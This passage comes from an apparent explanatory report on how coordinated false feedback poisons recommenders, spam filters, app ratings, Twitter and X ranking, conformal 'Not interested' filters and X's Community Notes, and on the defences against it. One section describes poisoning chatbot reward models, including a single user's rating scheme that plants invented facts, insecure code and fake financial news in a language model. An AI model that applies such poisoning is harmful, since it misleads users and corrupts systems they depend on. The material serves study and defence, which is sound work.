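Shuyi Wang's doctoral thesis, *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2024), also tests a way to repair the model after an attack. One of ten participants sent a reversed and enlarged copy of its model in every round, which clearly lowered the quality of the search results. The other nine then retrained from the beginning without it. Each had saved every tenth update from the original training, so it reused the size of those updates and recalculated only their direction. This took about one-seventeenth as many local training steps as full retraining,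 and the quality of the results approached that of a model that had never included the attacker.

This takes fewer resources than the full retraining that F-Secure thought companies would avoid. However, the server has to know which participant to remove, and that is much easier to work out among ten hospitals than among the millions of users of a public search engine.

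## Coordinated reports, low ratings and blocks

App ratings, reports and "Not interested" clicks are all explicit feedback. Most users rarely give any, so a small group coordinating its feedback can have a large effect.

### Gmail and the CNN app

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' corrections. According to Bursztein, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew it between the end of November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He says some of the most advanced spam groups regularly try this.

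These "not spam" reports could be powerful because few people check their spam folders. Suppose the filter has caught 10,000 copies of an advertisement, and 20 real recipients mark it as not spam by mistake. A spammer who controls 500 of the receiving accounts can submit 25 times as many reports. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four campaigns let more spam through, but they are good evidence that attackers thought the method worth repeating and that Google noticed them.

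In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to try to push it down the rankings in Google's Play Store and Apple's App Store. Bursztein gives no figures for the app's rank before and after. The effect on an app's average depends heavily on how many ratings it already has. For an app averaging 4.0 stars, 5,000 one-star ratings would lower the average to 3.86 if it had 100,000 ratings, but to 1.86 if it had 2,000.

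Attackers can also use positive feedback to harm others. According to Bursztein, they have often added fake engagement to legitimate content, either to hide which content they were promoting or to get an innocent owner punished for cheating. Fake likes on a photo therefore don't prove that its owner bought them.

### Blocks, mutes and reports on Twitter

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its recommendations. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the main formula added up weighted predictions of each user's reactions, much as X's does now. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, one person's reading of the code, gives a weight of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

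By the same reading, negative feedback about an author also directly affected the feed of the person who gave it. Twitter multiplied the scores of that author's tweets by 0.2, then raised the multiplier linearly back to 1 over 140 days, so that it reached 0.6 after 70 days. Each person's penalty changed only their own feed, however many people imposed one.

Readers of the code worried more about penalties on the account, which could reduce its reach even among people who had never complained about it. A post in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a blogger's collection of reactions to the release, lists blocks, mutes, abuse reports, spam reports and unfollows as signals that could lead to such a penalty.

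On 1 April, an Argentine developer raised the problem on GitHub, where Twitter had published the code. *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Flaw Receives Official CVE Number* (Constantinescu, 2023) names him as Federico Andres Lois. CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* quotes his post, which warned of "coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse". The same day, a Twitter user called "el gato malo" claimed that botnets and activists were already attacking accounts this way, and suggested counting only blocks, mutes and reports from accounts with a blue check mark. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied by asking who ran the botnets and offering a million dollars "if convicted".

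### What the vulnerability entry records

Two days later, MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software flaws, published the entry *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). According to the entry, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by arranging for many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and had done so "in the wild in March and April 2023".

The entry contains little evidence for that last claim. It doesn't identify a victim or include figures for how many accounts took part or how much reach anyone lost. Its references are the GitHub discussion, the code, a blog post and three posts on Twitter. MITRE wouldn't tell CyberScoop who had submitted the entry. The entry came out on 3 April, so "April" can refer only to about the first three days of the month.

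Its severity score is also less informative than it looks. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 7.5 out of 10, or "high". NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the ratings behind that score. They class the attack as simple and as needing no privileges, although it requires many accounts. They also give loss of availability the highest rating, which would suit a flaw that crashes a server, although the victim's account still works.

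On 2 June 2023, MITRE updated the entry to mark the flaw as disputed and add Twitter's position that the effect of negative feedback on ranking was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". MITRE kept the original description, including the claim that the flaw had been exploited, and the entry lists no corrected version of the code. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists exploitation as "none", which contradicts the description.

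Twitter's reply defended letting users block and report accounts, which nobody had objected to, and said that the effect on ranking is intended. Twitter did not deny that the method works. Lois's complaint was that a coordinated group could damage an account's standing and leave its owner with no remedy, a weakness that software can have even when it works as its designers intended. The code is reasonable evidence that negative feedback could lower an account's score, but the attacks themselves have only been asserted.

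A real mass-blocking campaign followed later that month, too late to be the one in the entry. Twitter had removed the free check marks it once gave to celebrities and politicians, so most remaining marks belonged to paying subscribers. *Elon Musk weighs in on campaign to block Twitter accounts* (Mollman, 2023) describes how the BlockTheBlue movement urged people to block every account that still had a check mark. Twitter suspended the campaign's own account. Mollman reports no effect on anyone's ranking.

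These blocks are hard to classify as true or false feedback. Many participants presumably wanted paying subscribers out of their feeds, so their blocks were sincere. But they were reacting to a badge and may never have read the blocked person's tweets. A model that treated the blocks as judgements of those tweets would learn something untrue, even though no fake account was involved.

### Negative feedback on X in 2026

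X still uses these signals. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 X published the weights it actually used. Social Media Today lists them as −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. X keeps adjusting them. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread about the code, the user Mick reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December.

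Social Media Today says that a penalty applies only to the viewer concerned, but other people's reports can still affect that viewer's predicted reaction through training. A small change in the predicted chance of a report matters because its weight is so large. Suppose training on false reports raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The penalty grows from 0.023 to 0.234. With a weight of 0.5 on likes, this increase lowers the post's score as much as a 42-percentage-point drop in the predicted chance of a like. Nobody outside X knows how many false reports it would take to change the prediction that much.

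### A guarantee built on "Not interested"

Platforms usually don't guarantee what will happen when someone presses "Not interested". In 2025, De Toni and other researchers proposed a recommender with a guarantee that, on average, the share of unwanted items in people's recommendations will stay below a limit the platform sets. A follow-up study, *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026), tested what an organised group could do to this recommender.

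The guarantee comes from conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a cut-off using past cases with known outcomes. A model estimates the risk r that a user will flag a video as unwanted. The system then removes every video for which 1 − r is below a threshold λ, so a higher threshold means stricter filtering. It fills any gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged.

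To choose the threshold, the platform sets aside feedback from Q users, called the calibration set. For each possible λ, it works out what share of each user's recommendations would be videos that the user had flagged, and averages those shares to get R̂(λ). It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

Q/(Q + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the promised limit. The second term is a safety margin that allows for the next user disliking everything. The promise holds on average if future users resemble those in the calibration set. It doesn't depend on the accuracy of the risk model, because a poor model simply leads to more filtering.

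Suppose the calibration set has 3,999 users with 20 recommendations each, who flag one video in 500. (Kuaishou's users, whose data the study used, flag far fewer.) The users' flagged shares add up to about 8. The platform promises a limit of 0.15 per cent, so the total plus 1 for the safety margin must not exceed 4,000 × 0.0015 = 6. The filter therefore has to bring the total down from 8 to 5.

Suppose 40 of those users are attackers who each flag two of their 20 videos. Together they add 40 × 0.1 = 4 to the total. If their flagged videos stay in the lists, only 1 remains for all the honest users. The filter must then remove about seven-eighths of what honest users would have flagged, instead of about three-eighths, and it also discards many videos they would have enjoyed.

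De Toni and colleagues prove the general version. With K attackers who each flag an average share r̄ of their recommendations, the expected share of unwanted videos for honest users is at most

max{0, α − K · r̄ / (Q + 1)}.

As a result of the attack, honest users see even less unwanted content than the platform intended, so checking whether the platform had kept its promise would reveal no problem.

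### Forty users against everyone else

An attacker's flag counts only until the threshold rises far enough to remove the flagged video from the list. The best videos to flag are therefore those with the lowest predicted risk, because the filter removes them last.

De Toni and colleagues called this strategy LowRisk. It requires the platform's hidden risk scores, so they also tried four strategies that outsiders could use: flagging the most-liked videos, the highest-ranked videos, all videos with a certain tag, or videos picked at random. The attackers made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the calibration set, or about 4 to 40 people. Each attacker flagged 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the videos they saw, except under the tag strategy.

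The data came from KuaiRand, a public set of viewing records from the Chinese video site Kuaishou that includes real "Not interested" clicks. The study simulated the attackers' clicks and measured the quality of honest users' top 20 recommendations. The target was a 25 per cent reduction in unwanted content.

Forty attackers who flagged no more than 1 per cent of what they saw lowered honest users' nDCG by up to 20 per cent. This appears to mean a fall of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, because the study's formula subtracts one score from the other without dividing by the starting score. Some of the study's other effects are smaller than they sound. For example, four attackers who flagged 0.1 per cent of their videos lowered nDCG by only 0.005, which the study reports as "5" times their share of the users.

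LowRisk did the most damage, and strategies open to an outsider did much less. When eight attackers flagged 10 per cent of their videos, LowRisk cut nDCG by about 10 per cent and recall, the share of the videos a person would have wanted that reach the list, by about 60 per cent. Flagging the most-liked videos instead cut nDCG by about 2 per cent and recall by about 10 per cent. When attackers flagged only 0.1 per cent of their videos, the outsider strategies that kept to that limit had little effect on quality. Flagging 10 per cent would also make attackers conspicuous, since De Toni and colleagues give the average flagging rate on Kuaishou as about 0.002 per cent.

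Recommendation quality fell largely because users were shown videos they had already seen. With 40 attackers using LowRisk and flagging 10 per cent of their videos, these repeats made up as much as 80 per cent of an honest user's recommendations.

### Why the attackers could not choose a victim

A group that wants to silence a creator or a subject needs to make particular videos appear less often, rather than worsen everyone's recommendations. De Toni and colleagues tested this by comparing attackers who flagged every video carrying a particular tag, about 10 per cent of the videos they saw, with attackers who flagged the same number at random. Honest users saw the tagged videos about equally often in both cases, whether attackers made up 0.1, 0.5 or 1 per cent of the calibration set.

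This happens because the threshold is calculated from the number of flagged videos in each list, regardless of which videos they are. A flag on a cooking video therefore tightens the filter for football videos just as much.

The experiment shows that attackers can't use the threshold to target a chosen tag, but the study recalculated only the threshold and kept the recommender and the risk model fixed. Other parts of a live service also learn from "Not interested" clicks. The service would probably retrain its risk model on new clicks, and the model could then learn that people dislike videos with that tag, much as the model in the example of thirty false preferences learned to favour testimonials.

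A stricter threshold can also unintentionally hurt some subjects more than others. De Toni and colleagues compared two groups of videos that users flagged at about the same rate, with no attackers present. When the system aimed to halve unwanted content, one group lost nearly 30 per cent of its exposure while the other's stayed fairly stable, because the risk model scored them differently. Attackers who tightened the filter could widen such a gap, but they would need to know the model's biases to predict which group would lose more exposure.

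### A separate threshold for each user

The proposed remedy calculates a threshold for each person from that person's own feedback. Attackers can then tighten only their own filters. Against 40 attackers using LowRisk, personal thresholds raised honest users' nDCG by up to 0.3 and their recall by up to 0.4, compared with the shared threshold. The number of repeated videos fell by about 99 per cent.

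Some of that gain would probably appear without an attack. Most people flag so little that their own filter has to replace only about 1.5 videos in each list of 20, but a shared threshold also replaces videos in their lists because of complaints from people who flag a lot. De Toni and colleagues point out that a few heavy users acting in good faith could tighten a shared filter just as attackers could. Flagging may also lead to more flagging, since people sometimes press "Not interested" because their recommendations are repetitive, and the filter responds by adding more repeats.

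A personal threshold is difficult to set because one person supplies much less data than thousands of people do. In the formula, Q becomes the number of that person's own records in the calibration set. The safety margin 1/(Q + 1) must not exceed α, even if the person has never flagged anything. For the example's limit of 0.15 per cent, that takes at least 666 records, and a newcomer has none.

De Toni and colleagues suggest starting new users with a preset tolerance, perhaps borrowed from their friends or from people who behave similarly. Borrowing would bring back some of the risk, though the study didn't test this. An attacker's accounts could imitate newcomers and pass on a distorted tolerance, as Lam and Riedl's fake film-rating accounts became trusted neighbours.

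### Ratings of chatbot answers

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their answers. Developers can use ratings like these to train a reward model, which scores possible answers the way a relevance model scores videos, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Developers commonly fit the reward model to pairs of answers, using the same logistic function as in the example of thirty false preferences.

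*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can reverse a small share of the recorded preferences. Reversing a preference has more effect than adding one, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The attacker in the earlier vaccine example had to add 21 false preferences to put the testimonial first, but could have done it by reversing 11.

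The attacker also has to decide which preferences to reverse. One method calculates gradients, as the programs that design fake users do. A simpler one picks the comparisons that most closely resemble the outcome the attacker wants to promote or demote. Wu and colleagues tried both on data from automated control, recommendation and written answers to prompts. In the most extreme case, reversing 0.3 per cent of the preferences achieved the attacker's goal every time. The simpler method often worked about as well as the gradient method, and sometimes better. Defences designed for other kinds of poisoning gave limited protection.

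*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user can teach a chatbot an invented fact by rating its answers. An ordinary user can't edit stored preferences and can only rate what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot has to state the fact before anyone can reward it. The attacker therefore writes a prompt that tells the model to choose at random between a false answer and a harmless one, then gives a thumbs-up if the false answer appears or a thumbs-down if the harmless one does. If the choice is even, 200 such prompts produce about 100 of each answer.

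After training on the ratings, the model became more likely to give the false answer to people who had never used the attacker's prompt. Hilel and colleagues used the method, which requires only a single user's prompts and ratings, to insert invented facts, security flaws in computer code and fake financial news.

The researchers did the training themselves, so a company that limited how many ratings it used from each person might have stopped the attack. But unlike a film or a video, an invented fact is something nobody else is asking about, so there may be no honest ratings to outweigh the false ones.

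## Defences, with X's Community Notes as the worked example

False feedback has to get past several barriers before it can change a ranking. The attacker needs accounts, and the service has to count what those accounts submit. The false feedback must then go undetected, affect the trained model, and get past any test the company runs before releasing that model. Companies rarely publish how well these barriers work. X's Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to misleading posts, is an exception because X releases both the scoring code and the ratings.

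### Costly accounts and capped influence

To rate notes, a person needs an X account that is at least six months old, in good standing and linked to a verified phone number. X told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that it admits applicants each week by a random process. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an account costs about $3 a month to maintain, based on cheap prepaid phone plans. Stricter identity checks would raise that cost but also exclude some honest people.

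Making attacks harder won't stop everyone. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, cite Facebook's report that it removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. They argue that services should train only on data from known sources, but add that real, identifiable people also have reasons to submit misleading feedback.

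Making accounts expensive is a better defence if each account has little influence on the model. One of Bursztein's three recommendations against model skewing is never to let a small group of users or IP addresses supply a large share of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user, or give each additional example less weight. Suppose an attacker's 50 accounts each file 200 false reports. With a cap of five per account, only 250 of the 10,000 reports count. If a user's nth report is instead given a weight of 1/n, each account's reports have a total weight of about 5.9, and the reports from all 50 accounts have a total weight of about 294. To get 10,000 reports counted under the cap, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts, which would cost $6,000 a month at $3 each.

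A cap of five reports per account has no effect on an attacker who spreads reports across many accounts, like the hypothetical Gmail spammer whose 500 accounts each submitted one. It would also discard 35 of the 40 reports that a conscientious volunteer might file.

Bursztein adds that reports and low ratings should never trigger a penalty directly. The company should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence.

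### Detectors and attackers who adapt

Detectors look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, or too much like one another. They work best against familiar attacks, as with the classifier that Fang and colleagues trained on examples of their own attack. Existing detectors were less effective against the profiles that Gu and colleagues generated with a language model, and one caught almost none of the fake histories in the *AlignPoison* experiments.

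Even a good detector flags many genuine users when fake accounts are rare. Suppose 10,000 of a site's 10 million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine users. It flags 9,000 fake accounts and almost 100,000 genuine ones. If the company deleted every flagged account, most of those it removed would belong to genuine users. It could instead give feedback from flagged accounts less weight, but then some of the false feedback would still count.

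For filters in general, Bursztein recommends combining several kinds of detector, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. Gmail, for example, uses a reputation system alongside several classifiers. He also recommends minimizing and delaying the information attackers get about what a filter has caught, since they test their methods against the filter and keep whatever works.

### What robust training can guarantee

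Some false feedback will escape detection, so researchers have also looked for training methods that tolerate it. Many of these come from federated learning, which the simulated hospitals used. In a common version, each participant sends the server a gradient, which gives the direction and size of a proposed change to the shared model. Researchers often assume that a malicious participant can send any gradient. Critics thought this assumption unrealistic, especially when the participants are machines owned by trusted organisations.

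Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, someone who can only supply false data can do as much as someone who can send malicious gradients. In their setting, each user n has a personal model θ(n), and everyone shares a global model ρ. In its simplest form, training minimises

Σ L(θ(n), D(n)) + λ Σ |ρ − θ(n)|²,

where L measures how badly a personal model fits that user's data D(n), and the second part keeps the personal models close to the shared one. Take any shared model that an attacker might want. A series of malicious gradients that settles on a fixed value can lead training to that model if and only if some set of false data can bring training as close to it as the attacker likes.

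The proof shows how to convert malicious gradients into data. Once the malicious gradients have converged, there is a personal model for which an honest user would send almost the same gradient. The attacker then submits enough examples consistent with that model for the service to learn it.

The theorem requires a convex loss, such as that of linear or logistic regression, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. It also requires training steps of constant size, and any user who supplies enough consistent data must be able to get a personal model close to the one they prefer. Deep neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, although the result can apply to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed. The theorem sets no limit on how much false data the attacker needs, so it is compatible with the hospital simulations, where tailored model updates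 could do more damage than false clicks.

Users of a recommender normally supply only data, but a company that does all the training itself still can't assume it is safe from the effects of gradient attacks. Mathematical limits on defending against those attacks also apply to data poisoning. If at least half the users are malicious, no training method can guarantee a result close to what the honest users want. With F malicious users among N, no method can guarantee that the shared model's distance from the honest users' average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users.

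In a small example, ten users each state a preferred value, and one of them is malicious. Nine say 0 and one says 1. If the user who said 1 is malicious, all the honest users agree on 0, so the answer should be 0. If the malicious user is one of the nine, eight honest users want 0 and one wants 1, so the answer should be their average, 1/9. Because the data are identical in both cases, a method that gives 0 in the first will also give 0 in the second, where it is wrong by 1/9 because it ignores an honest user.

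Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a simple protection by removing the square from the second part of the formula. The square makes a personal model pull harder on the shared one the further apart they are, so one user can drag the shared model anywhere. Removing it caps each user's pull. The difference is like that between an average and a median. If ten users say 5 and one says 1,000, the average is about 95, but the median is still 5.

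In a test with images of handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker tried to make the shared model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded on the squared version and failed on the version without the square. When the attacker was limited to submitting false data, 2,000 invented images were enough to attack the squared version effectively, despite the 60,000 honest ones.

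This protection can also remove honest people's influence. If 60 users say 1 and 40 say 0, the average is 0.6 but the median is 1, the same as if the 40 had never answered. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that honest people disagree about matters such as which words are abusive, and that discarding outliers can mean ignoring a minority's views.

### Checks before release and repairs afterwards

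Bursztein's other two recommendations apply once a new model is ready. The first is to compare it with the old one, for instance by running both on the same traffic without showing users the new model's results. The second is to keep a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of normal cases and known attacks that every new version must handle correctly before release.

A comparison of rankings before and after an update has to look at individual items, because an average can hide an attack, as it did on MovieLens. The films promoted in that attack would have stood out in a list of the biggest changes. But an item that is genuinely popular can also rise quickly, so somebody has to investigate each case, and a system that updates every half hour leaves little time for that.

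Comparing each version only with the previous one also misses gradual attacks. If an attacker raises a video's exposure by 1 per cent with each of 100 releases, no single change looks alarming, but the video ends up with 2.7 times its original exposure. A golden dataset can catch this because its answers don't change, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A search engine could put "vitamin K shot" in the set and require the CDC's page to rank above the blogs, but only if its staff already knew that this search was a problem.

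If the company releases a poisoned model anyway, the clean retraining that F-Secure described takes time. Suppose the company discovers an attack 60 days after it began and can replay the data from that point at 20 times live speed. New data keep arriving during the replay, so catching up takes 60/19, or about 3.2 days. Every later correction to the list of false accounts requires another replay. Removing those accounts leaves behind the genuine clicks that the poisoned ranking attracted, which are hard to separate from clicks an item would have received without the attack.

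Community Notes is easier to clean because its model is small. X recalculates the model's roughly 9 million parameters every hour from the full set of ratings (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), so if it discards an account's ratings, the next calculation leaves them out. But X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created, so a later clean-up would presumably not change that note's status.

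### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X counted only the majority, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. It instead uses a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. This is a form of matrix factorisation that predicts the rating user u gives note n as

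μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n).

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term i(u) is higher for generous raters, and the note term i(n) estimates how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, and is positive when the two match. The model estimates viewpoints from how people rated other notes, without any data on their politics, and the resulting scale typically follows the political divide.

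Training penalises large values, as in ordinary matrix factorisation, but the penalty on the rater and note terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints. X shows a note publicly only if its note term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

Suppose the overall mean and the rater term add up to 0.3 for everyone, so a rating of 1 leaves 0.7 to account for. Suppose every rater also has a viewpoint of +1 or −1. If only raters at +1 have voted and all rated the note helpful, the model can fit the 0.7 through the note term, the note's viewpoint or both. The penalty on the note term is heavier, so the best fit puts five times as much of the 0.7 into the note's viewpoint as into the note term.

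If raters on both sides found the note helpful, the note's viewpoint can't explain their votes, because a positive viewpoint would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other. The note term therefore has to account for the agreement. The table shows the results with fixed rater terms and penalties about as strong as X's.

| Ratings | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Passes both tests? |
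|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful, all from +1 | 0.11 | 0.54 | No |
| 200 helpful, all from +1 | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |
| 10 helpful from +1, 10 not helpful from −1 | 0.14 | 0.46 | No |
| 10 helpful from each side | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |

However many supporters vote at +1, the note term can't exceed a sixth of 0.7, or about 0.12.

The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. In the example, a note supported by all its raters, who are split evenly between viewpoints, needs 12 real ratings to reach 0.40.

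### Manufactured agreement

Because the model infers viewpoints from past ratings, an attacker can prepare accounts that appear to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on X's data up to January 2025, which included 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. After 100 ratings each, the model assigned their 100 simulated accounts viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4.

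They then estimated how many extra ratings it would take to push recent notes over the 0.40 threshold. Among notes scoring below the median of 0.24, between 7.0 and 10.7 per cent needed fewer than ten extra ratings, depending on how extreme the fake raters' viewpoints could be. Among all notes below the threshold, 27 to 32 per cent needed fewer than ten, but some of these were already close to passing. No note below −0.05, the level for "not helpful", could pass with fewer than ten.

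Beating the core model alone, without X's other safeguards, would cost an estimated $30.50 per note. That covers ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at about five cents of labour each. The simulation also left out later votes from real contributors, who might get a poor note removed once X displayed it. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at X.

The study also found that a "not helpful" vote can raise a note's score. With the rater terms fixed, fitting a note is like drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The note term is the line's height at viewpoint zero. If several raters at −0.5 liked the note, a "not helpful" vote from a rater at −1 makes the line slope up to the right, which can raise its height at zero.

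### X's safeguards against fake agreement

X looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings or recalculate scores without them. An attacker who reuses ten accounts on many notes saves money but makes the pattern easier to detect. X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, which affects both heavily reused accounts and the most dedicated volunteers.

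Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model treats a new account as neutral until it has given enough ratings to estimate its viewpoint. When a neutral rater finds a note helpful, the viewpoint product is zero and can't explain the vote. In the example above, twenty neutral supporters would raise the note term to 0.48, just as ten from each side did. X requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but accounts prepared to appear to be on opposite sides would satisfy this rule.

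As part of the *Gaming Consensus* study, X added a safeguard that asks a random sample of contributors to rate notes, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note as helpful. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X samples 1 per cent of contributors, the attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts. This raises the estimated price from $30 to about $3,000 per note. The estimate comes from the cost model, not from attacks on the live site.

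X publishes Community Notes ratings after a 48-hour delay, which gives attackers far more information than Bursztein would advise. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that, with this data, planning an attack takes few resources. But publishing the ratings also let outsiders study the weakness, and X couldn't withhold them without giving up public scrutiny of the system.

### Voting good notes down

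The sampling safeguard only stops notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a good note that a group has voted down. *Get Noted* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* report, found that a Telegram channel had openly asked its over 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its owner's X posts as not helpful. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it about a day later. The report doesn't show that the appeal caused the loss, and the subscribers may have sincerely disliked the note. The report also found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

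Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side. When these bad raters made up about 20 per cent of the total, the system published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate their own side's notes, bad raters could suppress 90 per cent of the target notes with as few as 5 per cent of the total.

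Raters who marked down every helpful note, regardless of side, could disable the system when they made up about 12 per cent of all raters. X filters out raters whose ratings match the notes' final status less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, this filter worked well against small numbers of bad raters, but above 12 per cent they changed the final statuses themselves, so their ratings appeared accurate. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

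X's data from June 2025 included about 1.15 million raters, so 5 per cent would be nearly 58,000. A group that size looks more like a large political movement than a small operation with fake accounts. Hiding one note that has only just passed the threshold takes far fewer accounts. In Laprevotte's offline tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted.

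### Giving careful raters more weight

Community Notes gives more weight to contributors with a good record of identifying notes that people with different viewpoints will find helpful. A rating normally counts towards this record only if the contributor made it before the note first received a helpful or not helpful status, so contributors can't improve their records by copying a known result.

Goyal and colleagues propose building such weights into the model itself. They multiply the note term by a number ρ(u) for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the model's estimates of note quality after it allows for viewpoint and generosity. Leaving out the penalty, a note's score is

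Σ ρ(u) · d(u) / Σ ρ(u)²,

where d(u) is the part of the rating that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. Suppose ten honest raters have d = 0.6 and five attackers have d = −0.4. With equal weights of 1, the score is 4/15, or 0.27. If the attackers' weights fall to 0.5, it rises to 5/11.25, or 0.44.

Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They changed the votes of up to 100,000 raters so that a third followed their political viewpoint, a third were random and a third were always "helpful". On average, the method gave these raters weights of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, compared with at least 1 for honest raters. A randomly chosen bad rater had a lower weight than a randomly chosen honest one about 96 per cent of the time.

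Attackers with good records were harder to stop. In another test, groups of raters who each had at least 50 earlier ratings voted down good notes from the opposite side. The new weights reduced the average squared shift in those notes' scores by 8 per cent for groups of ten, 39 per cent for groups of 40 and 31 per cent for groups of 80. An attacker who understands the system can behave well until an account has earned influence, then use that influence on the notes that matter. In the small example, attackers who keep a weight of 1 bring the score back down to 0.27.

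For notes with at least 200 ratings, the method also needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. But this test compared each model with its own later estimates, so it shows how quickly each model settles, not whether it settles on the right answer. In separate simulations where each note's true quality was known, the new method's estimates were closer to it than the existing model's.

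### What honest contributors lose

These defences also reduce the influence of honest people, especially newcomers and those with unusual views. Newcomers have to wait for admission. They then need a rating score of 5 before they can write notes, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026). That score rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. Under Goyal and colleagues' method, newcomers start with a normal weight, but the 1 per cent of raters with the lowest weights have less than half the usual influence. An honest person may look like a careless rater if they often disagree with the consensus for reasons that a single political scale doesn't capture.

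Community Notes can fail to publish helpful notes even when nobody is attacking it. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with only honest raters, the system failed to publish between about 30 and 80 per cent of helpful notes, depending on how the raters behaved. When 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3 per cent. The main problem is therefore probably that most notes get few ratings, which also makes them easier to manipulate.

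X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that, in a reconstruction of the core model, failed only because they scored below 0.40. About a third would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44 per cent had received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

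Authors whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Truong and colleagues cite figures in which the share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63 per cent in early 2023 to 44 per cent in late 2024. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) also found high turnover among authors. Fewer volunteers could mean fewer honest ratings to outweigh false ones.

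Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind five notes that X published earlier. The comparison uses eight measures, including the amount of support and opposition from each side, and the note must still qualify after an additional strongly negative rating. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 published notes to X's 91,670. Notes that both systems published appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the proposed rule. Among randomly sampled raters, 86 per cent of ratings for the added notes were favourable, compared with 91 per cent for all the notes X published.

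The proposed rule makes it harder to vote down good notes but easier to promote bad ones. With the rule added to X's system, one established account could suppress 5.6 per cent of its targets, down from 24.4 per cent. But five accounts could promote 17.7 per cent of their targets, up from 4.0 per cent. Requiring notes to qualify even after losing some of their support narrowed this gap, but fewer notes passed, and they appeared later.
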